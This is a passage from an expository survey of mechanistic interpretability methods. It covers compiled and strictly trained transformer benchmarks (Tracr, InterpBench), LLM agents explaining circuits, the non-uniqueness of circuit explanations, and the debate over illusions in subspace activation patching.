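| Method | What it suggested | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | There are several types | There is one physical type |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples have no direct connection with brightness |
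| Average the activity over regions of the chip | Regions have their own rhythms, much like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (a register for results) doesn't influence the other registers | It does |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

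Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods had found interesting structure but nothing close to the account that electrical engineering students learn. They recommended testing methods on artificial systems with a known design. They judged the results without scoring them, and their test conditions were unfavourable. They simulated only the first seconds of each game and could not make the chip repeat a single operation, although they thought doing so would have made the lesions more informative.

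The lesion results were all correct measurements. The mistake would be to infer from "this game stops without this transistor" that "this transistor is for this game". Jonas and Kording could recognise this mistake because their knowledge of the chip didn't come from the lesions.

Researchers studying a language model have no such design to consult. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) re-examined the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing the output of each of the model's components with its value on another sentence. On average, this changed the model's answer 2.8% of the time for components in the published circuit and 0.9% for the rest, but some components outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. These averages omit the first block of neurons, which Wang and colleagues had not studied. Replacing that block's output changed the answer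 99.9% of the time.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, where an ordinary compiler would produce machine instructions. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 so that its operations would correspond to things a transformer can do.

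A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` holds the five letters and `indices` holds the numbers 0 to 4. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, so 3 × `indices` is 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. To move information between positions, a program uses `select`, which marks the positions that each position reads from, and then `aggregate`, which averages a variable over the marked positions.

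Tracr keeps the variables in the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds its results to.

| In the program | In the transformer |
|---|---|
| Variable | Its own directions in the residual stream |
| Elementwise operation | Block of neurons |
| `select` | Attention pattern of a head, which determines where the head looks |
| `aggregate` | What the head copies from those positions |

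Tracr gives a numerical variable one direction, and the variable's value is the distance along it. A categorical variable gets one direction for each value it can take. These directions are all at right angles to one another, and Tracr reserves them for the whole depth of the network, even if the program needs the variable only once.

The compiler works in six steps.

1. It traces the program and draws a graph of which operations depend on which.
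2. It lists the values that each variable could take, a finite list because both the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each operation separately into a block of neurons or an attention head, using hand-designed templates.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers so that each comes after everything it depends on.
5. It lays out the residual stream and stacks the layers.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

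None of these steps involves training data.

### The fraction of x's

One of the programs that Lindner and colleagues compiled has three lines and computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x.

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` assigns 1 to every position that holds an x and 0 to the others.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
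3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions.

For the input "xacx", the variables take these values.

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Marked positions | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

The residual stream of the compiled network has 14 directions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. A block of neurons in the first layer fills in `is_x`. An attention head in the second layer then carries out the other two lines. Its attention weights always sum to 1, and Tracr scales up the scores that produce them until unmarked positions get almost no weight. At the letter c, the head therefore gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three positions, reads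 the values 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3.

Tracr's transformers alternate attention layers with blocks of neurons, starting with attention. The program needs neurons first, so the first attention layer and the last block of neurons do nothing. A tool that selects components should return the first block of neurons and the second attention layer and omit the idle parts, although researchers disagree about which individual connections belong to a compiled circuit. Finding variables is subtler, because the input already contains a direction for the token x, which carries the same information as `is_x`. A report that the network represents "this token is x" from the start would be correct about the information but wrong about where the program's variable appears.

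### Why a perfect score may mean little

A compiled network is much tidier than a trained one. Most of its weights and internal values are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Trained networks, by contrast, seem to represent more variables than they have directions by letting the variables overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes much of the difficulty of interpreting trained networks.

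It is not surprising that ACDC scores perfectly on compiled programs when it uses zeros as replacements, because idle components in those programs already add zero, which may not be true in a trained network.

RASP also excludes some things that language models do. A RASP program gives a definite output, while a language model's components raise or lower the probabilities of possible next words, as the name movers do for "Mary". A trained head can also spread its attention unevenly across positions, which RASP can only mark or leave unmarked. For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that even a method's failure on these tests could mislead, because the method might rely on a property that only trained networks have.

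"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" tried to make its networks more realistic by compressing them. The compiled weights stayed frozen while a single matrix was trained to compress the residual stream into fewer directions. The training penalised wrong outputs and any difference between the compressed and original networks' layer outputs. The x-counting network shrank from 14 directions to 6 without losing accuracy. It kept `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly separate and dropped the directions for the tokens a, b and c, which the program never uses.

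For a program that sorts numbers, however, the compressed network's layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way, although the network was almost perfectly accurate. The compiled network stored each number's target position as a category, with one direction per position, while the compressed network apparently stored it as a quantity along a single direction. Lindner and colleagues had trained only one matrix and penalized departures from the original, yet the compiled program was no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed network.

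### Training a network to follow a program

InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, is a more thorough attempt at realism. It has 86 small transformers, nearly all based on compiled programs. The researchers trained each one from scratch by gradient descent, but rewarded it for following a chosen program internally as well as for giving the right outputs.

The method builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their technique uses interchange interventions, originally a test, to train the network. The researchers first decide which component of the new network will stand for which part of the program. They then draw two inputs, b and s, and run both the program and the network on b, replacing the value of the matched part in each with the value it takes on s. Any disagreement between the two outputs adds to the loss.

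Gupta and colleagues noticed that this leaves the other components unconstrained. They illustrate the problem with a network of three components that is supposed to compute 3x + 2 using only one of them. Suppose the output is the sum of the three, and training has produced 3x in the intended component, x in the next and 2 − x in the last. The total is always correct. If b is 1 and s is 4, swapping the intended component gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is what the program gives for 4. The network passes even though the other two components, which should be idle, both depend on the input in ways that cancel out.

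Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty for this. It swaps a component that has no role in the program and requires the output to stay the same. In the example, swapping the component that holds x gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 instead of 5, so training would now penalize the network.

In the table, N is the network, P is the program, y is the right answer for b, and "C ← s" means that component C takes the value it has on input s. The loss compares the two entries in each row.

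| Loss term | Network's output | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | N(b) | y |
| Interchange | N(b; C ← s), where C stands for the variable V | P(b; V ← s) |
| Strictness | N(b; D ← s), where D stands for nothing in the program | y |

Each term has a weight, and there is a trade-off between the last two. In a small experiment, too little weight on strictness let the unused components interfere, while too much made the network follow the program less well. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed every interchange test and every strictness test on held-out data. Without the strictness term, several components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. With it, swapping any one of these components changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none.

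### How ordinary the results look

Gupta and colleagues compared these networks with ordinarily trained ones on the same tasks. For the x-counting program, they measured the KL divergence between histograms of the weights. For five tasks, they also ran ACDC at many thresholds, mean-ablated everything it rejected, and recorded how the accuracy changed. They calculated how closely the changes in each kind of network tracked those in the ordinary one.

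| Kind of network | Divergence from ordinary weights | Correlation with ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Interchange training | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Strict interchange training | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of training produce networks much closer to ordinary ones than compiling does. The strictly trained networks look slightly less ordinary than those trained the other way, but Gupta and colleagues consider the gap too small to interpret.

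The weight comparison is weak evidence. A histogram records how many weights have each size but not where they are, so shuffling the weights would destroy the network without changing the histogram. The ACDC comparison is more relevant because it measures how a tool performs on the networks. It also fits another result, that ACDC usually scored at least as well on the compiled version of a network as on the strictly trained one. The strictly trained version, which is more realistic, is therefore probably the harder test.

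### How the tools ranked

Gupta and colleagues then scored five tools on how well they recovered the circuit's edges in the 16 main networks. The tools were ACDC, two versions of subnetwork probing (one selects components and the other selects edges), and two versions of edge attribution patching. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the individual effects of all edges at once, instead of patching the edges one by one. The basic version uses a single gradient, and the other averages gradients at several points to get a smoother estimate.

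ACDC and the averaged version of edge attribution patching scored highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing on edges was close behind. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing on components 74% of the time, and higher than one from basic edge attribution patching 91% of the time. Conmy and colleagues' comparison on published circuits had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

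A larger set of known answers can evidently settle comparisons that a handful of published circuits can't. But part of this ranking may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until every test was perfect, and they suggest that these small gradients are one reason subnetwork probing and basic edge attribution patching did badly. ACDC doesn't use gradients. It normally inserts values from other inputs, and the networks had learned to respond cleanly to such values. The order could change on ordinary networks, for which the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) ranks methods separately.

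### The supply of networks

Writing the programs is now the easy part. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write 26 of their programs and took another 59 from TracrBench, which Thurnherr and Scheurer produced in 2024 with the help of language models. The TracrBench programs perform tasks such as checking whether each number in a list is prime.

Getting a network to follow a program is harder. Training one usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor, and success depended on the task, the random starting weights and the coefficient of the strictness term. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026) applied the same procedure to 30 more candidate programs from TracrBench and kept 8. One program didn't compile within the time limit. The other 21 yielded networks that failed to reproduce the program's outputs on new inputs, which is a more basic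 requirement than matching its internal steps.

The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues discarded 48 of the 84 InterpBench networks that come from RASP programs, because their circuits were the same as those of eight others. Checking for primes and squaring a number are different tasks, but a single block of neurons can do either by looking up the answer, so the two networks are nearly the same test for a tool that only locates components.

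Tan and colleagues needed a variety of networks with known circuits to train a graph neural network that predicts which edges belong to the circuit in a new network. They trained it on 25 networks and tested it on 16 others, where it reached a median AUC of 0.946. So few reverse-engineered networks exist that they could hardly support such training. The graph neural network may learn patterns specific to how InterpBench was built, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

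### Scoring explanations as well as locations

A program also specifies what each component is for. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used these known roles to test AI agents on 84 InterpBench networks, which are strictly trained rather than compiled. They traced each of the 163 circuit components to a variable in the source program and wrote down the component's role. An agent received the circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it made observations, proposed a role, and ran an intervention to test it, with up to three attempts.

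| Model behind the agent | Right category of role | Quality of role description | Right description of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belong to just one of the five categories, and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The descriptions are a better test, and the best agent scored 0.59 out of 1 on them. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted.

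Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two indirect object networks because of the memorisation problem that Haklay and colleagues described. An agent is much less likely to have read about a tiny network that flags spam words.

These circuits are very small, however, averaging 1.94 components. Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only one.

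### Whether the intended mechanism is the only one

Passing the tests used in strict training doesn't prove that the components outside the circuit do nothing. In the 3x + 2 example, suppose the intended component holds 3x and a supposedly idle one always holds 2. Swapping in the idle component's value from another input changes nothing, because that value is also 2. The network therefore passes every test, yet it would give wrong answers without that component. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that strictness allows constant contributions like this. Strictness also covers only the kinds of input used in training.

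Constant contributions probably explain much of what happened when Gupta and colleagues set single components to zero. In the network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing one component outside the circuit changed every output. Most of the outside components with large effects had values that varied little. The exceptions include a block of neurons in a word-counting network, whose role the researchers say they don't understand well.

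Mean ablation would leave a constant unchanged, though, because a constant's average is itself. Setting outside components to their averages one at a time had almost no effect, as one would hope, but setting them all at once, the usual test of faithfulness, did considerable damage in some networks.

| Network's task | Outputs changed by averaging the most influential outside component | Outputs changed by averaging all of them |
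|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's | 9% | 100% |
| Repeat tokens in a growing pattern | 0% | 36% |
| Copy the input | 1% | 37% |
| Abbreviate each token | 0% | 26% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0% | 0% |

The 100% figure is partly due to a strict criterion, which counts any shift of 0.05 or more as a change. But if only shifts above 0.25 count, about 16% of the outputs still change, and 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. By the usual measure, then, the built-in circuit isn't a fully faithful account of the network it is supposed to define. Gupta and colleagues reply that altering many components at once puts any network into an unfamiliar state, and that ordinary networks have the same problem. That may fully explain the result, but the same pattern would appear if the components outside the circuit could substitute for one another.

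Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) gave a specific reason to suspect this in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. The original strictness term swaps one unused component at a time and leaves the others intact. Two unused heads could both learn to do the circuit's work, and a later block of neurons could compare their results and ignore whichever one looked wrong. Swapping one head at a time would then reveal neither. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead include each unused component in the swap with a probability of 50%, so training often disables several together. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 networks they added later, but they made the 16 in their main comparison of tools with the original procedure.

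Anders and Garriga-Alonso also reviewed the early InterpBench networks and judged that some didn't work as intended and others had memorised their answers. They considered five the most robust, including the x-counter and the bracket network. In all five, zeroing at least one component outside the circuit changes the output, which is true of only three of the other eleven main networks. It may be hardest to train a network to keep its computation inside the assigned circuit when the task requires the most computation.

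Strict training also leaves open what happens inside a component. It matches whole attention heads to parts of the program, without specifying how the work inside a head is divided between selecting positions to attend to and determining what to copy from them. Gupta and colleagues therefore score tools only on whole heads, and their reference can't confirm or refute claims about the inside of a head.

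Anders and Garriga-Alonso had hoped to use networks like these to test sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's internal values into separate meaningful features. They saw that a bad result would be ambiguous. If the autoencoder didn't find the program's variables, it might have failed, or it might have correctly shown that the network wasn't running the program. Reading the weights would settle this for a compiled network, but a strictly trained network has weights much like an ordinary network's, so it would have to be reverse-engineered.

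## The view that a trained network has no single correct mechanism

Researchers who reverse-engineer networks and researchers who build mechanisms into them disagree about how to learn the correct mechanism, but both assume that there is one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and check each one. They nearly always found several that passed, and often thousands. In each case, the explanations were of a single network with fixed weights, so the result doesn't depend on differences between separately trained networks.

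### When two explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as a circuit and a mapping that translates the activations (the neurons' values) into the variables of an algorithm. For example, in the parity network that adds its bits one at a time, a mapping translates the partial sum into t. A mapping is consistent if running the network one step and then translating gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm one step.

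Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they meet the same criteria but attribute the behaviour to different algorithms, or to the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels of description don't conflict in this sense. Criteria lack identifiability if two conflicting explanations can meet them.

Researchers can look for an explanation in two orders. They can first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the output, and then work out what its components compute. Or they can first guess an algorithm the network might use and then look for parts of the network whose values behave like the algorithm's variables under interchange interventions.

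### The exclusive-or network

Méloux and colleagues tried both orders on a network that computes the exclusive-or of two bits. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They first searched for circuits by testing every subset of neurons and connections as its own network, with the rest deleted. Eighty-five circuits still got every answer right. They then read each circuit layer by layer, looking for a logic gate that each neuron could be computing and a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. When several gates fitted, they pursued each one. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete readings each, for a total of 45,543.

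The researchers started with two candidate algorithms and tried to match each one's intermediate variables to every possible group of neurons. They kept only mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. This left 159 "perfect minimal mappings", with some for each algorithm. "Minimal" here means that the researchers left out mappings that a broader one already covered, and is unrelated to the minimality of circuits.

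The paper lists individual readings for another network of the same size. One of its circuits has 24 readings. This circuit uses two neurons in the first hidden layer, two in the second (here called R and S), and the output. The two readings below both have the first layer computing p = NOT (a AND b) and q = NOT (a OR b), but they differ on the rest.

- In reading 1, R computes "p implies q", which is false only when p is 1 and q is 0, and the output negates R. The whole formula is NOT (NOT (a AND b) IMPLIES NOT (a OR b)).
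- In reading 2, S computes "p and not q", and the output copies S. The whole formula is NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b).

| Input (ab) | p | q | Reading 1: R | Reading 1: S | Reading 2: R | Reading 2: S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two readings use the same activations and differ only in their thresholds. The activation of S is lowest for 11, higher for 00, and highest for 01 and 10. A threshold of 0.777 groups 00 with 01 and 10, while a threshold of 0.987 groups it with 11. The readings conflict because the output depends on R in one and on S in the other.

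As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search in this experiment skipped circuits that used most of the network.

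Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. The reduction was statistically significant up to four gates. Language models perform many tasks with the same weights, so this is some reason to expect them to have fewer explanations per task. However, the experiment used at most six gates, and language models perform far more tasks than that.

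Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not enumerate the circuits in its early layers, which have up to 784 units, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers. Any valid circuit for the early layers can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has at least that many.

### What the counts measure

Large counts could mean that a network contains many mechanisms, or that the criteria are too loose. The published list of 24 readings gives some support to both explanations.

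Those 24 readings use only six sets of thresholds. Readings with the same thresholds give every neuron the same value on every possible input, and differ only on combinations of values that can't occur. For example, one reading labels S as "p or q" and another labels it as "p". These labels disagree only when p is 0 and q is 1, which would require both inputs to be 0 and 1 at the same time. If the same factor of four applied to the first network, its average of 535.8 readings per circuit would drop to about 134.

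Some of the rival algorithms are also the same explanation in different notation. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on this second network, and four had perfect mappings. Two of the four are `NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b)` and `NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b))`. Both map to the same pairs of neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron is called 1.

The two readings in the table may be partly compatible. The thresholds imply that each first-layer neuron in the circuit has three levels of activation, which fall as the number of 1s in the input rises. An account that kept all three levels would describe these neurons as counting the 1s, and the binary readings would be coarser versions of it. Méloux and colleagues allowed only binary variables, so their search could not return this account. The disagreement about whether the output depends on R or S would remain, but a researcher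 could investigate it by patching each neuron in turn, a test that the search starting with circuits does not include.

The search that starts with algorithms does intervene on the network, and it still found 12 perfect mappings. In some of them, either of two first-layer neurons can stand for "a or b". The network holds the same information in two places, so the difference is not just one of notation. The counts greatly exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, but even after correcting for this, there is often more than one explanation.

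Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst makes when looking for a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found alternative groups of neurons, more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low. Different circuits therefore don't always mean different mechanisms, but they may in some cases.

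### If the mapping can be anything

The mappings in the exclusive-or experiments were simple thresholds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
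3. In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Suppose that a network computes parity by counting, and a researcher wants to show that it chains exclusive-ors. By condition 2, a sufficiently complex mapping can recover the input from a layer's activations. It can then calculate t from that input and store it in one coordinate, keeping everything else in the others. When the researcher swaps in a different t, condition 3 lets the mapping convert the altered coordinates into activations that make the network produce whatever output the chain would give. The chain therefore passes every interchange intervention, even though the mapping, rather than the network, carries out the chain's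 computation.

The proof does not depend on where the weights came from, so it also covers any compiled network that meets the conditions. Building in a mechanism gives the researcher another reason to prefer it, but doesn't prevent a different mechanism from passing this test.

Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings to see whether gradient descent could find such matches. The simplest mappings assigned variables to individual neurons, linear ones could first rotate the activation space, and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

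In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to judge whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With linear mappings, the natural algorithm matched the first layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network held its variables. With non-linear mappings, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex mapping still reached more than 80%. Another algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at about 50% with every mapping, which the researchers attributed to the limited capacity of the mappings they used.

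They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their candidate algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet a non-linear mapping reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage of training.

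A match like this gives very little information about the model, since an untrained model has no algorithm for finding indirect objects. But interchange intervention accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences were different from those in the training sentences. The mappings had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the model's variable. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn one that generalises, so testing on new kinds of input can rule out some of the explanations that the theorem allows.

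*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that almost any physical object implements almost any program if any mapping between them is allowed. The usual response is to restrict the mapping, and most interpretability research restricts it to linear functions, for which the theorem doesn't hold. The same paper gives this choice some support, noting that nobody had yet shown a pretrained large language model to hold a causal variable in non-linear form. However, small recurrent networks do seem to hold some variables that way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings only to researchers who have reason to think the variables they want are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping can be before it starts solving the task itself.

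### Stricter criteria

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough to single out one explanation, and they ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple case in which two circuits tie for smallest. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either component leaves the output correct, so the circuit through A and the circuit through B both reproduce the network's output, but neither describes the whole network.

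Adding interventions on single components solves the problem here. Suppose X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0. The real network still outputs 1, because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 0 instead. Only the circuit with both components predicts the results of all these interventions, so the stricter criterion identifies it uniquely.

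Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar tightening for the search that starts with algorithms. Interchange intervention accuracy comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one. The full theory is stricter than the score, because the algorithm must account for all of the network's states and researchers must give a causal justification for leaving out any component.

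*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention doesn't necessarily show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own non-overlapping block of the network. That would make claims about location testable, but it could reject a correct algorithm if a network spreads several variables over the same neurons, as trained networks seem to do.

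Another proposal is to require several kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues cite a framework by Vilas and colleagues, modelled on cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers build explanations at several levels and test each in different ways. The Clock has this kind of support. Agreement between methods makes an explanation more credible, but a rival explanation might still pass the same tests.

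*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the premise that neither circuits nor mappings are unique, and compares interpretations by whether they are equivalent. If researchers could agree on a definition of equivalence, they could treat many of the 45,543 readings as one answer, and a tool would pass by returning any of them.

### The dispute over subspace patching

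A disagreement about activation patching shows why it matters when two explanations both seem to pass. Patching can replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, instead of a component's whole output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this kind of patching can make a network appear to use a direction it ignores.

A network that outputs whatever number x it receives illustrates the problem. It has three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output formula includes h₂ but not h₁. Since h₂ is always 0, only h₃ carries x to the output.

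We can run the network on 1 and patch in the values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs. The patch removes this difference by raising h₁ and h₂ by 2 each, which gives hidden values of 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch changes the output through h₂, a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

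Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues that uses gradient descent to find directions that have the intended effect when patched. They searched the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal, and the block of neurons in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little.

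| What they patched | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The percentages give the share of the gap between the two names' scores that each patch removed. At 100%, the names score equally on average, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher. All three patches have similar effects in the residual stream, but in the neurons most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues could also find such directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so they evidently didn't depend on anything the block had learned.

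Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that h₃, the direction everyone agrees is real, would also fail the test. Only the part of h₃ that points along (0, 2, 1) affects the output. When they patched just this part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

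This objection depends on how one scales the patch. Wu and colleagues left the shortened direction at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patches with directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but at length 1 the output is 5 and nothing is lost. However, the mixed direction also passes the rescaled test, because its readable part points along (0, 2, 1) too. So the test can't separate the real direction from the illusory one in this toy network, though it can in GPT-2, where the block of neurons writes to 768 dimensions instead of one.

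Wu and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. The direction in the neurons changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that the share of the gap removed can be misleading, because a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that circuits often divide work among several components, and that three components with an effect of nearly 50% each would be enough to change the prediction.

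Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got nearly the same results as Makelov and colleagues, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the neurons. Both groups accept that the toy network has more than one correct description, because rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer gives the mixed direction the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues reply that the same rotation in a language model would mix neurons with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence that a model's components have different functions.

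Makelov and colleagues concede that it is hard to define a "ground truth" explanation. The layer-8 neurons might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Patching along one direction would then reveal a signal that patching the whole block would hide. They consider this unlikely because they expect to find similar directions in every block of neurons between two communicating components, and they would be surprised if all of those blocks were involved.

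### Whether uniqueness matters

Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it lets a researcher control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues call this a pragmatic standard, under which explanations need not be unique as long as they allow prediction and control. They compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also questions the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition". It argues that different purposes can require different accounts, as they do in biology.

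Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute over subspace patching resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. That conclusion is premature, because the direction in the neurons hardly ever changes the answer and so fails Wu and colleagues' standard as well. A better test of the pragmatic view would be a direction that reliably controls behaviour but works through a pathway the network doesn't use.

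In experiments on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues could make a larger version of GPT-2 put the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris by patching a single direction. The effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. But they had fitted each direction to one pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, success with such a direction shows only that the patch returns the other prompt's answer, and the direction would probably fail on other facts.

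More recent evidence comes from *Parasite Features* (2026), which shows in theory and in experiments that even linear mappings can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a mapping let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations were less prone to this, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible mappings. The gender mapping might be good enough for a researcher who only wants to switch the verb, but it would give a false account of how the model makes verbs agree.

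Scoring an interpretability tool is closer to the second purpose, but the pragmatic view still allows it. A tool that returns a different mechanism from the published one would pass if its mechanism predicted the results of interventions at least as well, including on new kinds of input that neither mechanism had been fitted to. The published mechanism would then set the standard for predictive accuracy, and a tool would not lose points merely for naming different heads or neurons.

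## Whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm

The thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted each described a single network. Even if researchers agreed on the right explanation for one network, they would still have to check whether it holds for others trained on the same task. If training can produce different algorithms, an evaluation that assumes every network uses the same one could penalize a tool for a correct description. Researchers may still make this assumption because reverse-engineering each network takes a long time.

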